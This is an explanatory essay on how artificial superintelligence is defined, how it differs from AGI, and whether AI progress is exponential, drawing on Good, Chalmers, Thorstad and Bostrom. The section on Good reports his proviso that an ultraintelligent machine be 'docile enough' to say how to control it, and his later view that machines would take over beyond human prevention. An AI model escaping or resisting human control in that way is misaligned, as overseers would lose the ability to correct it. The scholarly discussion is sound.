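# Artificial superintelligence: what the term means, how it differs from AGI, and the claim that AI will keep improving exponentially

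## Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and exponential growth: the basic terms

Narrow AI is competent in only one field or task, such as playing Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers usually rank the three by capability, with narrow AI lowest and ASI highest. Much of the current argument about AI is about how far apart AGI and ASI are, and how quickly a developer could get from one to the other.

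Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had an official American meaning. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most of their documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) explains that the order applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term for now, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language for a definition. Anything the law already counted as AI therefore now counts as Super Intelligence, however modest its abilities. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX also used the new term on their third-quarter earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to Tom's Guide's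 *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Researchers argue over the older, technical meaning, which is far more demanding.

### Three questions behind every definition

Calling a machine "smarter than people" is incomplete without saying on how many tasks, by what margin, and compared with whom. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, raises the questions of how many tasks and compared with whom before giving its own definition. Every definition of ASI addresses these three questions, though some leave one unspecified.

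ASI differs from a very good narrow program in the number of tasks it covers. The journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats breadth and level as two independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Definitions of ASI therefore require superiority in "virtually all" domains or close to it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that nothing is truly general, human beings included, and cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. This objection has force against definitions that cover literally every problem, but much less against Genewein and colleagues, who consider only tasks of human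 interest and activity, a tiny and highly structured subset of all possible problems.

Definitions tend to be vaguer about how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. Zuckerberg's definition, which Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes, is AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Taken literally, that includes a system one per cent better than people at everything. Other definitions use "far surpasses", which excludes that system but doesn't specify how large the margin must be. It is also unclear whether speed counts. If it does, a machine that does a competent lawyer's work in a tenth of the time has a large margin over the lawyer; otherwise it has none.

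Definitions of superintelligence differ most in the comparison group, the people a system must beat. In a short paper on definitions, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes superintelligence as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans, so the bar is the best individual. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a higher bar, collective human expertise, and Genewein and colleagues also require a system to beat large groups of experts. These bars are far apart, since a large company can design and build an airliner but no single engineer in it could. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 wording, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later one and the Levels of AGI scale do not settle on one group either.

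Even the term "human-level" is imprecise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks or a way to add up a person's abilities. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That seems too strong for practical purposes, since one can still compare an AI with humans as long as one specifies which people and which tasks.

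### Three systems to try the definitions on

Definitions that look alike on paper can sort the same machine differently, so each definition will face the same three examples.

System A is a program that is superhuman in one field. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is the standard example, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is another. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude both from ASI.

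System B is a leading general model of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Models of this class perform far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier systems have already translated a 500,000-line code base from one programming language to another in under two weeks, at considerable expense. According to Outlook India's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps and produce false information.

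Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions, depends on the software used to run it. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% through the testers' standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. Which score counts as the model's ability also depends partly on how ability is defined. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster.

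System C is a hypothetical group of a million human-level copies of one AI, each running ten times faster than a person, so together they do ten million person-years of work every year. The group does more work than any company on Earth, although no copy is cleverer than a human being. The example raises questions about speed and numbers. It also depends on what "human-level" means, because a million copies of a median adult and a million copies of an outstanding engineer would achieve very different things. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so it is plausible to count the group as one system.

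### Why nobody agrees on AGI

The distance from AGI to ASI depends on where AGI begins, and there is no agreement on that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

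The most influential company definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions are based on cognitive tasks, and METR's wording is typical: a hypothetical system at least as capable as humans on nearly all cognitive tasks.

These are easy to take for two phrasings of one idea. They differ in at least four ways:

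- The charter wording requires a system to outperform people, where the cognitive family is content with a match.
- The charter's tasks are the ones somebody pays for. On a literal reading that includes building and nursing, which a system without a body cannot do, and leaves out any ability with no market.
- The charter demands a high degree of autonomy. A model that answers brilliantly but needs a person to steer it would fail.
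- The natural comparison group for paid work is the people who do that work now. An employer compares a diagnostic system with a radiologist, and the median adult knows no radiology.

On most readings, then, the charter sets a higher bar for AGI. Genewein and colleagues, whose definition belongs to the cognitive family, set AGI at the median human on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first such system will already be superhuman on many of them. A system at that level is still a long way from beating large groups of experts, while one that already outperforms professionals at most paid work is closer, and much of its remaining progress may consist of doing the same things by a larger margin.

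Other authors define AGI at opposite extremes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, which leaves nearly all the progress toward ASI still to come. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans have only a subset of the capabilities of a truly general system, so such a system would already be a superintelligence and there would be no gap between AGI and ASI. Neither position rests on a measurement of any machine. A forecast that "ASI will follow AGI within two years" can therefore be trivially true or wildly ambitious, depending on a definition of AGI that the forecaster may not have stated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to these differences in definition, while granting that real empirical disputes remain.

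Some definitions use economic results instead of ability. METR lists a profit of $100 billion, a figure from press reports about Microsoft and OpenAI, and world economic growth of 10% a year. These are easier to check, but they depend on what customers and competitors do as well as on what the machine can do.

System A is too narrow to meet any of these definitions. System B is AGI under some of them but not others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still regard present-day AI as narrow, while Agüera y Arcas holds that such models have been AGI for years. The median-human definition doesn't settle the matter, because System B is better than the median human at some tasks and worse at others. The charter's autonomy requirement counts against it, because it struggles with long projects. A single copy of System C meets the median-human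 definition. Whether System C meets the charter's definition depends on whether doing the same work sooner counts as outperforming people, and on whether it can also do jobs such as nursing.

Company leaders have recently used the term AGI loosely. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing for Astra, where Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed his listeners to the AGI era. He said that no contractual trigger depended on the term any longer. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had contained one. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived, and the AGI Society found no definition or test in either man's statement. Huang had offered one earlier, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*: an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the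 chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released its o3 model, attributes the many definitions of AGI to an underlying mismatch. It argues that people care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself. A system's abilities are only loosely linked to its effects, since industries take years to adopt a new tool, so the essay concludes that no threshold of ability has special significance. This argument is persuasive about the day a company declares that it has achieved AGI, but less persuasive about ability itself, which can matter a great deal without a sharp threshold. The same is true of ASI.

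### Four kinds of growth

Claims about the path to ASI usually include a claim about speed, often that progress is exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. An exponentially growing quantity therefore always takes the same time to double. At a growth rate *g* per year, this doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about four years at 19%. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve starts out much like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling.

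The table starts all four at 100, with numbers chosen so that each reaches 200 in year 4.

| Year | Linear (+25 a year) | Exponential (about +19% a year) | Hyperbolic (800 divided by years left until year 8) | S-curve (ceiling of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 141 | 133 | 146 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 250 | 283 | 400 | 254 |
| 7 | 275 | 336 | 800 | 278 |
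| 8 | 300 | 400 | infinite | 300 |
| 16 | 500 | 1,600 | no value | 386 |

The hyperbolic column doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. No physical quantity can become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to lower the growth rate long before the date when the formula reaches infinity, making the curve S-shaped.

The first three rows matter most for reading a chart of AI progress. Up to year 4, the columns never differ by more than 17 points, so with ordinary measurement error an observer could fit any of the four curves to the data. By year 7, the largest value is almost three times the smallest. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AI forecasts: when accelerating and decelerating forces compete, the difference between their growth rates decides the long-run outcome but is hard to measure at the start.

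### A level and a rate

ASI is a level of ability, while the claim that AI will keep improving exponentially is about the rate of improvement. Either could happen without the other, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

If ability could be measured on the table's scale and ASI began at 350, the S-curve would pass that mark in year 11 and then nearly stop rising, so ASI would arrive without sustained exponential improvement. The linear column would reach 350 in year 10. If ASI instead began at a million times the starting value, the exponential column would need about twenty doublings, or eighty years, to reach it. If that growth stopped after thirty years, there would have been three decades of exponential improvement without ASI. ASI also requires breadth, so System A could double its strength at Go every year without getting any closer to it.

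The quantity growing exponentially is often an input, such as effective compute, which is available computation multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If each step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability advances one step a year, which is linear growth. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes, and anything between them, possible. They add that, by speeding up AI research, AI could in principle make growth faster than exponential.

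Anyone who claims that AI is improving exponentially needs to specify which quantity is doubling, because ability has no natural unit. A test score out of 100 cannot keep doubling, however fast AI improves, but the length of task a model can complete has no such limit.

Early AGI researchers expected machines to surpass the human level because, as Goertzel told Musser, it "is an arbitrary point." That is a reason to think progress need not stop at AGI, but it doesn't establish when ASI might arrive or what growth curve AI would follow.

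## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965

The idea that machines would pass the human level of intelligence and then quickly far exceed it goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good came to the subject through artificial neural networks, after IBM asked him to evaluate an early one in 1960, according to the documentary film-maker Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good expected the first to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them.

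"Ultraintelligent" is Good's word for what most writers now call superintelligent. He compares the machine with the best person at each intellectual activity, so it has to far surpass the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, though he didn't quantify "far". No human could meet this standard, since nobody is the best at everything. Because "any man" means one person at a time, a machine that met it could still be outperformed by a large company. The definition excludes physical work, which avoids the problem that OpenAI's charter definition of AGI has with jobs such as nursing and building.

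### From one machine to an explosion

The famous argument takes up one paragraph of a paper about fifty pages long, much of it about meaning and recall in the brain. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. This is true by definition.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
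4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the explosion depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. One machine designs a better one, which is also better at designing machines and so designs one that is better still.

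The proviso about docility applies only to the claim that people could stop inventing. A machine that was not docile could also set off the explosion. Barrat complains that writers who quote the paragraph usually cut the proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He takes the two together to mean that Good thought humanity needed such machines to solve problems like the nuclear arms race, but also knew that they could turn out badly. The proviso is strange because it assumes that people will have to learn from the machine itself how to control it, so they would be relying on its advice before they had any independent way to enforce good behaviour. Good remarked, in the full paragraph that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, that people seldom raised the point outside science fiction. By 1998 he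 was much more pessimistic, and wrote in an autobiographical note, quoted in Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction" and that people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

Good's definition doesn't guarantee that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Large organisations design modern computer chips and AI models, so a machine that beats every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than the company that built it. I think running many copies of the machine would probably solve this, since a thousand copies of something better than the best engineer in every speciality would make a formidable company. But that adds the assumptions that the machine can be copied and that the copies can coordinate.

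### Whether each step gets easier or harder

A bigger gap in Good's argument is the step from designing better machines to an explosion, because each improvement could be very small. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and every machine designs a successor that is 10% better. The forty-ninth successor scores more than 10,000. Suppose instead that the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The scores level off at about 121. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but only the steady 10% gains produce an explosion. Good's paragraph gives no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones.

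Good also didn't say how long each round of design would take. Forty-nine rounds would take less than a year at one a week, but almost a century at one every two years. Ord calls the time per round the generation time and argues that it has been neglected in recent models of AI progress.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers set out to make the hidden assumptions explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine:

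- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Good's machine starts the intelligence explosion, whereas Chalmers's superintelligence is what the explosion produces. The meaning of a forecast can therefore depend on whose definition it uses. "Superintelligence will set off an intelligence explosion" fits Good's definition, while "an intelligence explosion will lead to superintelligence" fits Chalmers's.

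His argument has three premises, which he named himself:

1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a successful ban. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, whereas Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

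Chalmers defended the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that if unguided evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate design should be able to as well. The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods, such as brain emulation, leave no obvious room for improvement, because a more accurate emulation copies the same mind more faithfully without making it more intelligent. With machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and Chalmers expected either to lead to AI+.

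The amplification premise is Good's argument, and Chalmers filled the gap in it with what he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine people can design. The best machine people can design is at least as intelligent as the one they just built, so the next machine is at least 10% more intelligent than that one. The same reasoning applies to every later machine, which rules out the sequence that stalls at 121.

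Chalmers noted that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred, and only for some class of systems that people can build. Whether it holds depends on how one measures intelligence. He conceded that for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the thesis to scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves much to intuition.

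Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create systems that program better still, and it requires other abilities people care about to improve along with it. This version suits systems with uneven abilities rather well, because it shows how an explosion could fall short of ASI. Programming ability might increase sharply while the ability to settle a war barely improved, and such a machine would be closer to System A than to Good's machine. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make any explosion interesting, but he called the extent of the correlation an open question.

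### Thorstad's objections

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, makes the most direct attack on the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, which leaves the equivalence premise largely alone. He disputes amplification, particularly the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he puts the burden of proof on its defenders. He points out that fast growth often stops. A well-known model published in 1960 predicted that world population would reach infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

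Thorstad's first specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. This objection directly challenges the proportionality thesis. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, a designer who is 10% more intelligent may produce a successor that is only 5% better.

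Chalmers had regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. His main evidence against them was that Turing designed a computer while an average person would design nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was, he said, small. Thorstad gives two good reasons why this example doesn't support a general law. First, it comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Thorstad adds that the gap in design ability may not have been small.

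Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion either, because research effort can grow to offset them. In Thorstad's own example, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because the industry added enough labour and money to compensate. Human researchers are slow to train and expensive to hire. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in their efficiency also enlarges the research workforce, and Ord describes models in which this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats diminishing returns as the obstacle to an explosion, and works out the conditions for overcoming it. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders already include diminishing returns in their models. So Chalmers's simple form of the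 proportionality thesis looks doubtful, but an explosion could happen without it if research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit growth because a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up enormously and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity could plausibly be among the parts that don't speed up. This mostly casts doubt on the words "soon after" in the amplification premise. It is a serious problem for anyone who expects superintelligence within days of AI+, but Chalmers allowed decades, and a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of present-day progress into one. Ord takes the possibility of an explosion more seriously, but reaches the compatible conclusion that a period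 of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

Physical limits could stop the chain of improvements altogether. Thorstad again uses chips as his example. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. If such limits came early enough, there could be AI+ without AI++, and the amplification premise would be false.

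It therefore matters how early growth meets these limits. Thorstad argues that they will slow growth but doesn't estimate how far above the human level they lie. Chalmers had already given a partial answer when he argued that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the maximum possible intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Such an explosion could happen even if intelligence has a ceiling, as long as the ceiling is high.

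Thorstad also argues that results grow more slowly than inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a strong objection to inferring growth in intelligence from growth in hardware, although Chalmers's premises don't require that inference. It is weaker as a measurement of how fast ability grows. Chalmers's worry about logarithmic scales applies in practice to chess and Go, where players are ranked by Elo rating. A fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the expected odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the odds rise exponentially when the rating rises linearly.

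Thorstad's case is strongest against growth by a factor of a thousand or more. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That might be enough to meet Good's definition, which doesn't specify how far the machine must surpass people, but Chalmers's comparison with a mouse clearly requires more. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of Thorstad's argument and still expect a machine that beats the best person at every intellectual task.

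### Good's definition and the three systems

System A, the program that is superhuman in one field, does not meet Good's definition, which requires superiority in all intellectual activities. AlphaGo, for example, far surpasses every human Go player but cannot design a machine.

System B, a leading general model of late 2026, does not meet Good's definition because its abilities are uneven, and a single activity at which some person is still better is enough to disqualify it. But the process Good described, in which machines design better machines, may start before any machine meets his definition. Ord lists cases in which AI has already helped to write code for new AI systems, run experiments to improve them and find a more efficient way to multiply matrices. He calls these examples minor, but they show that machines well below the level Good had in mind can contribute to machine design.

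System C, the million fast human-level copies, is harder to classify. No single copy qualifies, and Chalmers assumes that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence. If the whole group counts as one machine, it far surpasses any individual at work that can be divided among many people, such as testing chip designs or searching a legal archive. It might still fail at work that depends on one exceptional insight, particularly if the copies are of a median adult, so on a strict reading it is not ultraintelligent. But it might do enough work on machine design to start the chain of improvements that Good described.

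## Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and its three forms

The best-known definitions of superintelligence since Good's come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the fields he names range from social skills to wisdom and creativity in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

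### What the wording lets in and keeps out

Bostrom's 1998 definition compares a superintelligence with the best humans in each field. His 2014 definition compares it with "humans", which could mean typical ones. The next chapter of the 2014 book compares it with "the best current human minds", but requires it to outperform them only across "many very general cognitive domains", rather than virtually all. A machine that outclassed the best physicists, engineers and lawyers but wrote poor novels and negotiated badly might meet the book's second definition but not its first. Bostrom calls the first tentative and the second "still quite vague", so it would be unfair to hold him to their exact wording. Taking "humans" to mean the best humans fits the rest of the book.

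The 2014 version also replaces "smarter" with "cognitive performance". Bostrom never says exactly what intelligence is, and defining superintelligence by performance means he doesn't have to. Both versions leave open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on. In 1998 he mentioned a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities.

"Greatly" in Bostrom's definition means by a large margin, but he doesn't specify how large. A machine that outperforms the best chemist only by as much as one good chemist outperforms another would not qualify, but the definition is too imprecise to determine exactly when a steadily improving machine would. Bostrom gives a rough figure only for speed, where "much faster" means multiple orders of magnitude, or at least a hundredfold.

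Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" allows a few gaps, whereas Good's definition required superiority in every intellectual activity. In a footnote, Bostrom says that a very fast system that could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka would still count as superintelligent, because he cares about abilities with economic or strategic significance. The phrase excludes Deep Fritz, a chess program, but doesn't specify how many gaps are too many. The number of gaps also depends on how one divides up the domains. A machine that cannot persuade people has one gap if persuasion is a single domain, but four if sales, diplomacy, teaching and courtroom advocacy count separately.

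The phrase "of interest" limits the definition to domains people care about. A zebrafish's intelligence suits its own needs very well, but a superintelligence doesn't have to be better than a zebrafish at meeting those needs. The limit also protects the definition from the "No Free Lunch" objection. The drawback is that interests change, so a list of domains written in 1800 would have omitted debugging software.

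### Speed superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. The emulation is a computer simulation of a brain, detailed enough to do the brain's intellectual work. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

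In one calendar week, such a mind would get 10,000 subjective weeks. That is 70,000 days, or about 192 years. If it never had to rest, it would have 1.68 million hours, as many as a person working 2,000 hours a year puts in over 840 years. The passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reprints also describes a dropped teacup that seems to sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, so the right figure is just over one hour, which is still long enough to read a scientific paper.)

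The argument that such speeds are possible starts by comparing neurons with microprocessors. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, uses this ratio to estimate how fast a digital brain could think. If reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor flips, one after another, a digital brain would still be 10,000 times faster than a human one. This is a good argument that physics permits very fast minds, but it is much weaker as a forecast about any particular machine, because it assumes enough hardware to run all the neurons at once and ignores delays in moving data between them.

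A fast mind would still have to wait for the outside world. At ten thousand times human speed, a cell culture that takes a week to grow would seem to take about 192 years, and for reasons like this Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer digital work. At a million times human speed, a light signal across the globe would seem to take as long as a jet flight does now, so fast minds that worked together might want to run in the same building. Bostrom is also unsure whether a human-like mind could live through thousands of subjective years without psychological problems.

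In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) mentioned a distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used "weak" for human minds that only run faster, and in 1993 he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. It probably would not, but humans are a better starting point than dogs. People already use writing, mathematics and computers to work through problems they cannot hold in their heads, and a faster mind that did 192 years of such work every week could achieve a great deal.

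### Collective superintelligence, and whether a company already counts

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The system's overall performance across many very general domains must be such that it "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", a phrase EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* repeats from the book. Groups do best when they can split a problem into parts, then solve and check each part separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a chain of hamburger restaurants.

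To illustrate the full-blown version, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times Earth's population. If one person in every 10 billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time, and new ideas and technologies would develop very quickly.

Speeding up one mind usually increases ability more than adding minds does. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also spend time communicating, but they benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

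PhilGoetz, a commenter on the guide, criticized the MegaEarth example. He pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger scientific workforce has not produced proportionally more Newtons. Using four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, which would mean the total rate of advances stayed flat. The estimate is weak evidence because he had not published the analysis, and because people who compile lists of great discoveries may pick a similar number from each period regardless of how much scientists discover.

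The commenters also disagreed about the cause. PhilGoetz blamed limited attention, because scientists cannot read or absorb most of what their colleagues produce. Others thought, as Thorstad does, that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each of his experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. The cause matters for AI because copies of an AI that could share memories might overcome the limits on attention, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

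Large companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom wrote in 1998 that they are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The *Superintelligence 5* guide gives a similar example of shoplifting at Target, an American retailer. An employee can react to a theft as quickly as anyone else, but the company's greater intelligence helps only if its managers planned for theft months or years earlier.

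In 2014 Bostrom still denies that firms and academic communities are superintelligences, but his reason has changed. His book treats them, and even humankind, as collective intelligences, so he can no longer exclude them for not being intellects. They fall short because a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every current cognitive system, and they are themselves current cognitive systems. Bostrom adds that a 50% increase in world population would not make humanity superintelligent either. He uses the early twenty-first century as his baseline, and concedes that by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of today's, present-day humanity might be close to superintelligent.

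This second answer is true by stipulation. That is sensible, since a word that covered every large company would be little use for describing a new kind of machine. But it sets a much harder test for groups than for single minds, which only have to beat the best individuals. The 1998 answer is more informative because it explains that organisations lack the ability to respond quickly and competently on almost any subject.

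A group could pass even the harder test without being wise. Bostrom imagines an organisation that can invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, but neglects a risk to its own survival and collapses.

### Quality superintelligence

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that the idea is murky, since nobody has experience of minds above the human range, so he reasons from cases below it. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, yet none of them has complex language or makes elaborate long-term plans. Something about the structure of the human brain must account for much of the difference. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum simple tunes, although their minds are otherwise normal.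 This suggests that some talents need specialised circuits, and there may be other useful talents for which no human has the circuits.

Bostrom suggests that a mind with such talents might be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He expects this advantage to matter most for problems whose parts depend on one another too heavily to be solved or checked separately. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and it is doubtful that a large group of hack writers could have produced its equal. Some strategic and scientific problems may be like this too, though Bostrom is only guessing about which ones.

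Bostrom still regards the three forms as equivalent in "indirect reach", meaning that any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College, called this an odd conclusion to draw about an intelligence that is merely much faster. His doubt is reasonable if building a better mind requires an idea that no human could have, however long they thought. But evolution produced human minds without any insight, so a long enough search can sometimes replace it. Bostrom also grants the same indirect reach to present-day humans, but only by supposing that they will eventually build a superintelligence, so the equivalence is not evidence that they can.

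### Whether intelligence is something one can exceed

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking and different minds have them in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, so even squirrels are not less intelligent than people in every way. Kelly expected AI to bring many new kinds of mind, each better than humans at some things and worse at others.

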